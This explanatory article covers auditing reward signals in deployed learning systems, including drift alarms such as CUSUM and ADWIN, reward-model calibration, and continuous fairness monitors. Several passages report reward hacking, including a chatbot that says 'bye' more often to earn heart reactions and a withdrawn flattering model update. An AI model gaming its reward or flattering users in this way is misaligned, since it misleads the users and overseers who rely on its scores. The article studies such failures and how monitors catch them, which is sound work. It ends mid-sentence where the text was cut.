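# Auditing reward signals in deployed learning systems: drift detection, fairness penalties and the limits of automated monitoring

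## What a reward signal is and how it can shift after deployment

Many machine-learning systems are trained with a reward signal, a score for each output or action that training pushes the system to increase. The score can be a single number or the sum of several. The policy is the system viewed as a rule for choosing outputs or actions. Developers use reward signals to train chatbots, advertising delivery systems, code-completion tools and some of the models that make decisions about people. In most of these cases, the score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the outcome people want. A proxy that matches that outcome well at launch can match it badly a year later, even if the average score holds steady or rises.

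### Three forms of reward signal

The simplest reward signal is an engineered formula. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a thermostat that must keep a room at 70°F. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise, and the policy is the rule that turns the heater on or off. Anyone can read the formula and see what it rewards. Developers of language models also use this kind of reward when a program can check the answer, for instance by running tests on generated code. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that such checks are narrow, because a program that checks only the final answer gives a lucky guess the same score as a sound derivation.

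A reward model is a trained model that scores outputs in place of a human judge. Developers can use one when no formula can grade the output, as with a letter of condolence. People can usually say which of two letters is better, so developers train the reward model on many such judgements. They can then use its scores to train a letter-writing chatbot on a huge number of drafts that no person reads.

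The last form of reward signal is live user feedback. The code editor Cursor suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer either accepts it by pressing the Tab key or keeps typing. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 when the editor shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 25%. The choice of reward values therefore determines how often the tool interrupts people. Cursor takes one and a half to two hours to release a new version of the model and collect the data for the next training step, so the model continues to be trained while it is deployed.

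A system can also combine these forms. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta wanted to use the heart emoji that people can attach to a chatbot's message. Because only about 0.1% of messages receive one, they trained a reward model on a million examples to predict the chance of a heart, and combined its score with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

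### Training a reward model from comparisons

The usual recipe starts with a prompt and two answers, A and B. A human rater picks the better one. Training then looks for a scoring function r under which the raters' choices come out as probable as possible, using a model of choice that statisticians call Bradley–Terry:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), turns any number t into a probability. If t is the difference between two scores, equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%.

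The formula depends only on the difference between the scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves that adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged, because the constant cancels in the subtraction. The constant can be different for each prompt. For example, if one version of a reward model gives two answers 1.2 and 0.2, and a retrained version gives them 4.2 and 3.2, both versions predict that 73% of raters will prefer the first answer, but the average score rises from 0.7 to 3.7. Raw averages from two versions of a reward model therefore cannot be compared when monitoring reward over time.

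A single frozen reward model has a milder form of the same problem. The zero point of its scores is arbitrary for each prompt, so the average can rise or fall merely because people start asking different questions. Scoring old and new policies on one fixed set of prompts avoids this. Rescaling the scores does not necessarily help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compares reward models whose scores run on different scales, so it subtracts the mean of each training batch and divides by the standard deviation. This is sensible for training, but it sets the average of every batch to zero, so a chart of those averages would stay flat whatever happened.

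### Five things that can move

After launch, the inputs may change, as when people bring a chatbot new topics, harder questions or other languages. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that many reward models become less reliable when the subject or difficulty of the questions shifts. A dashboard of average reward may well show the change, but it cannot show whether the cause is worse answers, unfamiliar questions or a different mix of zero points.

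The reward model may also change, because its owner retrains it or collects new labels under new instructions. Average reward can then jump overnight, but the jump is almost meaningless as a measure of quality.

Training also moves the policy away from the kind of output the reward model was trained on, even if the reward model stays frozen. According to Wang and colleagues, a higher score tends to go with better work early on. Under stronger optimisation, the policy reaches outputs that the reward model's training data hardly covered, and superficial features can dominate the score there. Earning high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage is called reward hacking. Developers commonly penalise the policy's distance from the starting model, which slows this movement but doesn't stop it.

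The Meta experiment had a mild form of this problem. Messages containing "bye" were about twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. Han and colleagues trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. In live tests, the version with the heaviest weight drew 28% more hearts than the baseline, but its average helpfulness score fell by 16%. The share of its responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in one conversation it kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. A dashboard that tracked only hearts would have shown an improvement. OpenAI has had related problems with released models. It withdrew a flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, and its *Where the goblins came from* links a tendency to mention goblins to a reward signal used in training.

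The link between reward and true outcome can also weaken while inputs, reward and policy all stay the same. If the thermostat's sensor ages and begins to read five degrees too high, the reward remains at 1 while the room is cold. With user feedback, the link is statistical. Han and colleagues found that when the share of a new user's messages that received hearts was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. That result describes one population of users at one time, and people may start to use the heart differently. Average reward cannot reveal this change because it does not include the true outcome, which has to be measured separately.

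Last, the mix of groups among the people affected can change. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) followed models that predict complications after surgery through 1.7 million operations at US veterans' hospitals. Women's share of the operations rose from 7.6% in 2013 to 11.5% in 2023. Because an overall average gives a small group little weight, a ten-point fall in accuracy for women at a 7.6% share would lower the overall figure by less than one point. The accuracy gap between women and men widened over the decade in all three original models, although the study does not attribute this to the changing share. An automated detector that monitored calibration (how well predicted risks matched actual rates) across the whole population triggered four corrections to the pneumonia model, but these did not affect the widening of that gap.

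A dashboard of average reward can register a change in the inputs, the reward model or the policy, but it cannot show which of them changed. A policy that is hacking its reward will usually appear to be improving. The dashboard also cannot detect a weakening link between the reward and the intended outcome. It reflects a change in group composition only if the groups earn different average rewards, and even then it does not show how each group is faring.

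### Measuring fairness between groups

Seeing how a system treats different groups of people requires a fairness metric, a number that compares their treatment. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) defines the three metrics in common use. The following example uses a hypothetical lender to show how they work.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 500 |
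| Would repay | 600 | 200 |
| Would repay, and approved | 480 | 160 |
| Would not repay, but approved | 20 | 15 |
| All approved | 500 | 175 |

The selection rate, the share of applicants whom the lender approves, is 50% in group A and 35% in group B. The difference in selection rates, also called the demographic parity difference, is 15 percentage points. The ratio of selection rates, or disparate impact ratio, is 35/50 = 0.70, below the 0.80 minimum under the American four-fifths rule. The true-positive rate is the share of people who would repay that the lender approves. It is 80% in both groups (480 of 600 in group A and 160 of 200 in group B), so the difference in true-positive rates is zero.

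One set of decisions thus fails on two metrics and passes perfectly on the other. The explanation lies in an identity set out in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026):

selection rate = base rate × true-positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate

The base rate is the share of a group that would repay, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-repayers who get a loan anyway (5% in both groups). Only the base rates differ, at 60% for group A and 40% for group B. If group B's base rate rose to 50% and the lender changed nothing, the group's selection rate would rise to 42.5% and the ratio to 0.85, so the lender would now pass the four-fifths rule. The selection-rate metrics can also stay the same when the lender's decisions get worse. Suppose the lender began approving only 140 of group B's 200 repayers, but 35 of its non-repayers. It would still approve 175 people, so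 both metrics would be unchanged, while the true-positive rate for group B would fall to 70%.

The same difference in selection rates can also produce very different ratios. Rates of 2% and 1% differ by one percentage point, as do rates of 50% and 49%, but the ratios are 0.50 and 0.98. When selection is rare, a few decisions can change the ratio substantially, as *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) also notes.

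The metrics also require different data. Selection rates require only the decisions and each person's group, though privacy law may prevent an organisation from recording the group. True-positive rates require the outcome, and a real lender never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), fairness is very hard to estimate without such labels, and impossibility theorems limit what any method can do.

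### Abrupt and gradual drift, monitoring and auditing

Drift is a change over time in inputs, scores, behaviour or outcomes, and fairness drift is a change in a fairness metric after deployment. Some drift is abrupt enough for staff to notice easily. Davis and colleagues describe a hospital model for detecting sepsis whose alerts rose by 43% in the early months of the coronavirus pandemic, after which the model was temporarily switched off.

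Gradual drift has no single moment of change. In *Fairness Drift*, Liu (2026) studied property-tax assessments in Cook County, Illinois, where assessors had long valued cheap homes at a higher fraction of their sale price than expensive ones. In the county's southern suburbs, prices rose much faster in the cheapest neighbourhoods than in the most expensive ones. A measure of the bias against cheap homes shrank by nearly a fifth (from −0.46 to −0.38, where zero means no bias) before the county revised any assessments. This drift happened to favour the owners of cheap homes. In 2023 the boom stalled in the neighbourhoods where it had been strongest, and the county's new valuations there came out too high.

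Slow movement of this kind is hard for an alarm to detect. Suppose the gap between two groups' approval rates starts at 2 percentage points and widens by 0.2 points a week, and an alarm sounds when the gap has risen by a threshold of 3 points. Whether and when it sounds depends on the reference window, the past data with which the monitor compares current data. If that window is always the previous four weeks, the measured rise is always half a point and the alarm never sounds, although the gap passes 12 points within a year. If the window is fixed at launch, the alarm sounds in week 15, a detection delay of 15 weeks.

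In monitoring, software continuously computes the same numbers on live data and raises an alarm when one crosses a threshold. An audit is an examination against a standard, in which someone chooses the question, gathers evidence (possibly new evidence) and reaches a verdict. Both appear in law. Liu notes that New York City requires an annual bias audit of automated hiring tools, while the European Union's AI Act requires providers to collect performance data throughout a system's life but does not specify what should trigger a review. Routine monitoring has been slow to include fairness. According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), a well-known checklist for production systems contains seven monitoring tests, none of them about fairness, and two popular open-source fairness toolkits evaluate a model at only one point in time.

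Researchers and engineers have proposed five ways to catch these shifts: setting statistical alarms on the reward scores, monitoring fairness metrics continuously, adding a fairness penalty to the reward, checking a random sample of cases against real outcomes, and testing the reward model directly. Advocates of these methods disagree about whether monitors detect a reward that gradually becomes misleading, whether meeting a fairness threshold reduces the harm, whether a monitor still works once its output is used in training, and how long an audit's findings stay valid and who can repeat it.

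## The case for statistical alarms on reward scores

Factories have long measured items as they come off the line and investigated when the measurements shift more than chance would explain. Statistical alarms do the same for reward scores. The operator decides how many false alarms the staff can tolerate, software monitors the scores continuously, and someone investigates each alarm.

The main advantage of a statistical alarm on reward scores is that a system that learns from a reward already computes them. True outcomes often arrive late or never, and *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) calls it impractical to track a model's errors directly where labels take a long time to arrive. An alarm on scores can start on the first day and cover every output. It can also detect shifts too small to see on a chart. If individual scores have a standard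 deviation of 1, the average of 10,000 of them has a standard error of only 0.01, so a shift of 0.05 is five standard errors.

The alarm can respond to rises as well as falls, so it can react to reward hacking. It cannot identify the cause, but it can prompt staff to investigate while the change is still small. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that even a complicated language-model system often reduces to a sequence of numbers over time. Statisticians have worked on detecting changes in such sequences since the 1950s.

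### Adding up small deviations

The statistician E. S. Page introduced the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, in *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954). To use it on rewards, an operator could score the policy's answers to a fixed set of prompts every day. A reference period supplies the normal level of the daily average and its standard deviation. Each later average becomes z_t, the number of standard deviations by which day t lies above the normal level. The software then updates a running total, starting from zero:

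S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k)

The alarm sounds when the total, S_t, exceeds h. Each day's update subtracts the allowance k from the total, so ordinary ups and downs tend to cancel out. The total can never fall below zero, so a long quiet period does not offset a later rise.

With k = 0.5 and h = 5, a single day three standard deviations above normal adds 2.5 to the total, and the next five normal days remove it. If the average jumps by one standard deviation and stays there, each day adds about 0.5, and the alarm sounds after about ten days. A second total that uses −z_t detects falls. The Page–Hinkley test, a closely related method used in several of the experiments below, measures deviations from the running average of all the data so far.

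### The price of fewer false alarms

A higher h makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones. Suppose the daily values are independent and normally distributed, and k is 0.5. With h = 4, a CUSUM for detecting rises gives a false alarm about once every 340 days on average and detects a jump of one standard deviation in about 8 days. With h = 5, it gives a false alarm about once every 930 days and detects the same jump in about 10 days. The delay grows roughly in proportion to h, while the time between false alarms grows exponentially.

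In 1971 Gary Lorden proved that every detector faces this trade-off. If the average time between false alarms must be at least γ, and γ is large, the worst-case average delay cannot be much less than ln γ / I, where I is the amount of information each observation provides about the change. A CUSUM designed for the size of the change achieves this limit. For a jump of d standard deviations in normally distributed data, I equals d²/2, so halving the jump quadruples the delay. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) still uses Page's and Lorden's results as the benchmark for alarms on groups of interacting AI agents.

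A strong argument for CUSUM is that an operator can state the false-alarm rate in advance and know that no other method would detect a change much faster at that rate. But real reward scores do not quite meet the assumptions behind this guarantee, because they can have weekly cycles and the same users come back day after day. The operator then has to set the alarm threshold, h, by running the alarm on past data from a period that staff believe was normal.

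### Adaptive windows and whole distributions

CUSUM requires the operator to choose a reference period and a size of change. Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published a method in 2007 that requires neither. ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent values and looks for a point that splits it into an older part of length n₀ and a newer part of length n₁ with different averages. It signals drift when the averages differ by more than

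ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / 2m ), where n = n₀ + n₁ and m = 1/(1/n₀ + 1/n₁)

The parameter δ controls how readily ADWIN gives false alarms. The formula assumes values between 0 and 1, so an operator would first have to rescale raw reward scores to that range. With δ = 0.002 and a window of 2,000 scores split into equal halves, the two averages have to differ by 0.12 to trigger an alarm. With 200,000 scores, a difference of 0.014 is enough. While ADWIN finds no change, the window grows and the test becomes more sensitive. After an alarm, ADWIN discards the older part of the window. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) describes it as effective against both abrupt and gradual drift.

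The average score can stay the same while individual scores change, for instance if half the answers get better and half get worse. Two-sample tests therefore compare whole distributions. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test plots the share of scores below each value for each sample and takes the largest vertical gap between the two curves. The population stability index, common in credit scoring, sorts both samples into bins and adds up (p − q) × ln(p/q) over all bins, where p and q are the two samples' shares in a bin. Other methods train a classifier to tell old data from new and raise an alarm if it succeeds.

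These tests come from settings where someone runs them once. If a monitor runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate on 30 independent days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 79%. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records with 14 features and a fixed reference. With no drift and 50 records a day, the stability index raised an alarm on all 30 days. Alarms fell to 1.6 days with 200 records a day and to zero with 300 or more. Arithmetic explains most of this. With ten bins and n records, chance alone produces an average index of about 9/n, which is 0.18 at 50 records, just below the usual alarm threshold of 0.2.

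The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did better in the same experiment, raising false alarms on fewer than one day in 30 at every batch size. It also detected up to 90% of the days with drift when Singh shifted people's ages. Singh reports that a stricter threshold, which corrects for testing many features, reduced false alarms but missed more drift. But the detailed false-alarm counts are identical with and without the correction, so the experiment is weak evidence for that claim.

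### Gradual drift and the reference window

The choice of reference matters more for gradual drift than the choice of test. Suppose the average reward rises by 0.01 standard deviations a day, with no noise, and the alarm is a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5. Against a fixed reference, z_t is 0.01 × t. It stays below k until day 50, so the total stays at zero. The excess over k is 0.01 on day 51, 0.02 on day 52 and so on, adding up to 4.96 by day 81 and 5.28 by day 82, when the alarm sounds.

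Now suppose the reference is the average of the previous 30 days. The middle of that window is 15.5 days in the past, so the difference between today's reward and the reference levels off at 0.155. Because that is below k, the total stays at zero, and the reward could rise by three or four standard deviations in a year without an alarm. The moving reference hides the drift, as it did with the widening gap in approval rates, and a better statistical test on the same comparison would not change that. Lowering k to 0.1 would let the total grow by 0.055 a day and trigger an alarm after about three months, but ordinary noise would also trigger many more false alarms.

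Noise makes gradual drift harder still. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, ran ten detectors with their default settings on 16 datasets and found that they generally did worse on gradual drift than on abrupt drift. The detectors watched the errors of a classifier. On one artificial stream with gradual drift, the results depended heavily on which classifier supplied the errors:

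| Classifier | Detector | Items between false alarms | Items until detection | Drifts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | ADWIN | 9,728 | 518 | 40% |
| Naive Bayes | CUSUM | 91,195 | 2,858 | 60% |
| Hoeffding tree | ADWIN | 6,846 | 603 | 20% |
| Hoeffding tree | CUSUM | 70,801 | 975 | 40% |

CUSUM gave about a tenth as many false alarms as ADWIN, but it was slower and missed more drifts, as expected from Lorden's result. Both missed a substantial share of the drifts. Reward scores are a different kind of data, but nothing about them suggests that gradual drift would be easier to detect.

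Defenders of statistical alarms can reasonably reply that monitors should keep a fixed reference and watch several time scales at once. In the example above, comparing today with a 30-day window that ended three months ago gives a difference of about 1.05, well above k. *Robust Outlier Detection and Low-Latency Concept Drift Adaptation for Data Stream Regression* (2025) combines a CUSUM for abrupt shifts with lagged moving averages for slow ones, each with its own threshold. Running more alarms produces more false alarms unless each one is made stricter, but this is a modest drawback.

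A fixed reference is less suitable when the policy is supposed to improve. Each successful update moves the score further from its level at launch, so improvement alone eventually sets off the alarm. The operator could reset the reference after each approved update, but this would turn it into a moving reference. If the operator in the example did this every two months, the total would reach only 0.55 before each reset, and the alarm would never sound. Wang and colleagues note that, similarly, measures of how far a policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting model do not show whether the move was good or bad. An operator who expects improvement therefore needs something to compare the score with, such as human judgements.

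### Tests on automated judges

The most direct evidence on such alarms comes from automated judges, which are language models that score other models' outputs. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) considers a company that monitors its chatbot's average score from a judge and sees it fall. The chatbot may have become worse, or the judge's supplier may have changed the judge without telling anyone.

Li's solution is a set of 200 anchors, old outputs with human ratings that never change. The current judge scores one anchor for every five items in the live stream. The monitor tracks the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones, which only a change in the judge can move.

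Li uses a betting test to decide when the gap has shifted. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and repeatedly bets that the gap has shifted. If the judge has not changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 100 units is at most 1%. Li runs ten such gamblers, one for each direction of change in each of five scoring criteria, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 10% however long the monitoring lasts, a guarantee that a daily significance test lacks.

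Li compared this test with two alternatives on chatbot answers and on summaries. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, with a change after the first 300, and Li repeated each experiment 60 times. Li either replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave slightly higher scores, or told the original judge to be stricter. In the table, the first figure is for chatbot answers and the second for summaries.

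| | Rolling z-test | Calibrated Page–Hinkley | Betting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on streams without drift | 75% / 67% | 8% / 3% | 3% / 3% |
| Detected the new judge | 73% / 83% | 8% / 40% | 97% / 83% |
| Detected the stricter instructions | 73% / 83% | 65% / 100% | 97% / 100% |

The rolling z-test, which Li describes as the industry default, repeats an ordinary significance test at every step. Its apparent sensitivity is misleading, because in 16 of the 60 runs on chatbot answers it raised an alarm before the change had happened. Page–Hinkley raised few false alarms but rarely detected the new judge on chatbot answers. The betting test did well on both false alarms and detection, although it typically took about 500 items to detect the new judge. These results strongly support the principle of fixing a false-alarm rate for continuous monitoring, and they count against the way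 many teams apparently monitor reward scores now.

If the judge stays frozen while the policy moves towards outputs that the judge overrates, scores on the anchors do not change, so they cannot reveal the problem. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, address this problem, in which a fixed judge agrees less with people because the material it scores has changed. Their monitor averages the judge's error over the most recent human-rated cases and triggers a revision of the judge's instructions when the average reaches a set threshold. In experiments with induced drift, such revisions could restore the judge's agreement with people, but no single schedule worked best in every setting. The experiments also supplied human ratings promptly and for every case, which few deployments could arrange.

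Human labels also help staff interpret an alarm. In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) built artificial data streams in which either the inputs or the rule linking inputs to correct answers changed. ADWIN and Page–Hinkley, which monitor a model's errors, raised alarms in both cases, even after Oda calibrated them to give no false alarms on stable streams. An operator who retrained the model whenever the inputs changed would have used 2,000 labels to gain 0.2 percentage points of accuracy.

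Oda's own monitor measures the two kinds of change separately. It gave no false alarms in 40 runs and identified the type of change correctly every time, though it needed 500 to 1,650 items. Measuring the rule requires labels, and when the labels arrived 1,000 items late, so did the alarm. For a reward model, the inputs are prompts and answers, and the labels are people's judgements. A stream of scores contains neither, so an alarm on scores alone cannot distinguish the two kinds of change.

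### Reward models on unfamiliar material

A change in the inputs matters because reward models may score the new inputs less accurately. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. If a reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, training finds the closest fit on the outputs in its training data. Once the policy produces different outputs, a different fit would be closest, and even unlimited training data from the original policy would not have prevented the resulting error.

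In an early experiment, reported in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, Pikus, LeVine and colleagues (2023) randomly inserted, deleted or replaced words in the prompts and responses given to a reward model for summaries. The model's accuracy, meaning how often it gave the higher score to the response people preferred, fell as they changed more words. Changing the responses reduced accuracy more than changing the prompts did.

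The researchers also examined calibration, or how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy. The reward model's confidence fell along with its accuracy when responses were heavily corrupted, but with light corruption, accuracy fell first and the model was overconfident. This is a problem for gradual drift, which begins with material only slightly different from the training data. However, random words are a crude imitation of real change, and the study covered only one reward model.

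More recent results are mostly similar. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, built reward models from four language models. The one based on Llama 2 was right on 72% to 74% of comparisons from the same sources as its training data, but on only 65% and 62% of those in two general benchmarks. The one based on Qwen2.5 scored 77% on the first benchmark, slightly higher than on data from its training sources, so the gap partly reflects how hard each test is.

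A change in who uses the system may be a bigger problem. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models on picking responses that suited users with different preferences, and the best model succeeded 49% of the time.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) measured calibration while the policy was changing, which is closer to deployment. Agnihotri and Kapoor used an automated judge from their own company to train a small language model on mathematics problems. The judge estimated the probability that each answer was correct, and they compared its estimates with an answer key it had no access to. Over 25,600 answers, the judge's probabilities differed from the actual success rates by 0.074 on average, compared with 0.141 for a judge built on the same underlying model that used ordinary next-word probabilities. The better judge underestimated the success rate by about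 5 percentage points throughout the training run, and the error did not grow.

The same judge scored answers too high on problems that the policy mostly failed. It gave them an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. If a deployed system behaved like this and its users moved from ordinary problems to hard ones, the average score would fall by roughly 15 points less than the true success rate. An alarm might still sound, but the drop in score would understate the problem. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems.

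In one test, a conventional reward model's raw scores, converted into probabilities with the sigmoid function, averaged 0.90 on answers of which 47% were correct. Training on comparisons fixes only the differences between scores, so an operator should not read such an average as a measure of absolute quality.

### Alarms that need no labels

Some methods try to detect declining accuracy, rather than just change, without waiting for labels. Liu and colleagues advise developers to track disagreement among verifiers after deployment, alongside the distribution of scores. The reasoning is that models trained on the same data tend to agree on familiar cases, where the data leave little room for different answers, and can differ more on unfamiliar ones.

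Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, turned this idea into an alarm called D3M, which they presented at the NeurIPS conference. It has three steps:

1. **Train.** The developers train a classifier whose last layer produces a probability distribution over possible scores for each class. Drawing from that distribution gives many slightly different versions of the model's predictions.
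2. **Calibrate.** They take random batches of familiar cases that they kept out of training. For each batch, they compute how often each version disagrees with the main model and record the highest rate. Many batches give a range of normal values.
3. **Deploy.** The monitor computes the same maximum for each new batch. It raises an alarm if the value lies above, say, 90% of the normal ones, which sets the false-alarm rate at about 10%.

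The third step uses neither labels nor the original training data, which a hospital might not be allowed to keep. In tests on three datasets where accuracy was known to have fallen, D3M detected the drop 69% of the time for heart-disease records, 74% for everyday photographs and 99% for images of tissue samples, using batches of 50 cases. With batches of 10, the rates were 38%, 40% and 89%. The results for heart disease varied widely between runs. An older method, Detectron, did better on the first two datasets, with 82% and 83% at 50 cases, but it needs the training data and has to retrain models during monitoring.

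A test on hospital records shows D3M's main advantage. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on data from before 2018 to predict deaths within 14 days, then ran it on later half-years. The patients changed somewhat, but accuracy hardly fell and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and added more and more patients from other age groups, accuracy fell clearly and D3M detected it. An ordinary test for changed inputs would have trouble telling these two situations apart.

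Nguyen and colleagues tested classifiers, not reward models. The method could probably work for reward models too, since choosing the better of two answers is a classification task. But disagreement can reveal only errors on which the versions differ, and D3M's versions differ only in the last layer. If they all score long answers higher, they will keep agreeing as the policy's answers get longer and worse.

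Another approach is to look for outputs unlike the reward model's training data. Pikus and colleagues adapted the energy score, −ln(e^r₀ + e^r₁), where r₀ and r₁ are the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. A high score is supposed to mean unfamiliar material. The measure detected heavily corrupted text more easily than lightly corrupted text, so it was weakest where the reward model was overconfident. A worse problem for detecting reward hacking is that higher rewards always produce a lower energy score, so if a policy learned to earn undeserved rewards, its outputs would look more familiar.

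Miao and colleagues avoid this by examining the reward model's internal representation of each answer. They train the reward model to discard information that does not help predict human preferences. Then they record where the starting model's answers lie in the remaining representation. They measure how far each new answer lies from those answers, allowing for their normal spread in every direction. A new answer counts as an outlier if a distance at least that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The warning signal is the share of new answers that are outliers.

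In training runs with four language models, the share of outliers stayed low at first and then rose sharply when hacked answers appeared, although GPT-4, not people, decided which answers were hacked. The alarm compares answers with a fixed reference, so a policy can improve without setting it off as long as its answers stay within the normal range. Miao and colleagues found that outliers in a standard reward model did not reliably correspond to hacked answers, so an operator who wants this alarm has to train the reward model for it from the start.

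## The case for continuous fairness monitors

An average reward score combines results for all groups, so an alarm based on it can fail to go off when one group's treatment gets worse. A fairness monitor computes a fairness metric from the system's live decisions. Its advocates want operators to estimate fairness after every decision, with an error bound on each estimate, rather than rely on a certificate issued before launch.

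*Algorithmic Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2025) argues that a one-time fairness check assumes a stable environment, and that this assumption is often wrong once a system interacts with people. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of voice assistants, which understand native English speakers better than non-native speakers. If dissatisfied non-native speakers stop using an assistant, its developer collects less of their speech, and the next version may serve them even worse.

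A system can also be fair on average across all possible runs yet unfair in every individual run. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with coins, but the same could happen in lending. Suppose a lender tosses a coin at launch to decide which of two groups to favour, then keeps to that rule. Neither group is at a disadvantage before the toss, but one always is afterwards, and only the lender's actual decisions reveal which.

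Laws mostly tie reviews to the calendar or to changes in the system. Colorado's 2024 act, as Liu notes, required an impact assessment at deployment, every year, and within 90 days of a substantial modification. A 2026 replacement drops the assessment. If fairness changes because the applicants change, the next review could be many months away, whereas a continuous monitor keeps checking between reviews. A regulator could also run a monitor without access to the model's internals if it received the decisions and each person's group.

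### Evidence that fairness moves after launch

Deho, Bewong and colleagues (2024), in *Is it Still Fair?*, tested whether models stay fair when their inputs change. They trained 26 models, 22 of which used some method for improving fairness, on an early part of each of five datasets, then measured ten fairness metrics on two later parts of each. Two datasets covered courses at an Australian university between 2015 and 2020, and a third contained synthetic bank-fraud records spanning eight months. The other two had no dates, so the researchers shifted the data artificially.

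No fairness method kept its models both accurate and fair across all the datasets and metrics. In one comparison, the least fair model in the earlier periods became the fairest in 2020. The shift in each group's inputs did not predict the size or direction of the unfairness. On one course, the disadvantaged group's inputs had shifted more than the other group's in both later periods, but the difference in error rates went against that group in the first of those periods and favoured it in the second.

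If this holds generally, an alarm on inputs cannot replace an alarm on the fairness metric. But the evidence is thin. Each course had fewer than 1,500 students over six years, so gaps could move by several points by chance alone, and each dataset had only two later periods, too few to judge a correlation well.

Davis and colleagues' study of surgical patients is far larger, and all its drift was real. They trained models on operations from 2013 to predict readmission, death and pneumonia within 30 days, then measured performance by race and sex every quarter from 2014 to 2023. The pneumonia model became less accurate for both Black and white patients, but its accuracy fell faster for Black patients. The readmission model also got worse, but the gap between the two groups stayed about the same.

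The automatic corrections did not stop the pneumonia model's accuracy gap between women and men from widening. But six corrections to the readmission model brought its gap back to near the original size, and two corrections to the mortality model slowed the widening of its gap.

The metrics also gave conflicting results. At launch, the pneumonia model was 9 percentage points more accurate for women than for men, but its true-positive rate was 18 points lower for women. It gave women fewer mistaken warnings and fewer correct ones. In later years the accuracy gap widened. The calibration gap narrowed because calibration got worse for men. An operator therefore has to decide which metric matters for the intended use before setting up a monitor.

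Even in this large dataset, some estimates were imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 18-point difference ran from 1 to 34 points. Women had about 3,700 operations a quarter. If 2.3% of these led to pneumonia, the rate for the whole population in 2013, there would be about 86 cases, and the standard error of women's true-positive rate for the quarter would be more than 5 points.

Disparities in hiring have also varied over time. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) found this in the operational records of a public employment agency's semi-automated hiring system. It concludes that evaluating only the automated components is not enough, because human discretion also affects the outcome. A monitor should therefore track the final decisions as well as the algorithm's recommendations.

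A change in a metric does not identify its cause. Liu argues that the measured effect of a single deployment reflects the state of the property market as much as the quality of the algorithm. Comparing several metrics can help narrow down the cause. Changing base rates alone can move selection rates, as with the hypothetical lender. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that some other metrics stay constant under such a change if the classifier is the same and qualified and unqualified people each look the same to the model as before. If selection rates drift apart while true-positive and false-positive rates stay constant, changing base rates are the likely explanation.

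### Updating group rates one decision at a time

The simplest monitor stores two numbers for each group: the count of decisions so far, t, and the approval rate, R. When a decision arrives, x is 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection, and the monitor computes

R_t = (x_t + (t − 1) × R_{t−1}) / t

If a lender has approved 60 of 100 applicants and rejects the next, its approval rate falls from 60% to 59.4%. The monitor can calculate the new rate without storing the earlier decisions.

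The next step is the error bound. Suppose that everyone in a group has the same fixed chance of approval and that the decisions are independent. With probability at least 1 − δ, the observed rate is then within

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / 2t )

of the true chance. To monitor the gap between two groups, the software subtracts one rate from the other and adds the two error bounds. It uses δ/2 for each group, so that the total chance of an error stays below δ.

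This bound is valid at any one moment, but a monitor produces a new interval after every decision. In their 2025 paper, Henzinger and colleagues prove that with a fair coin, an interval of this kind is certain to miss the true value at some point if the tosses continue forever. Cano and colleagues give a wider bound that holds at every moment together with probability 1 − δ:

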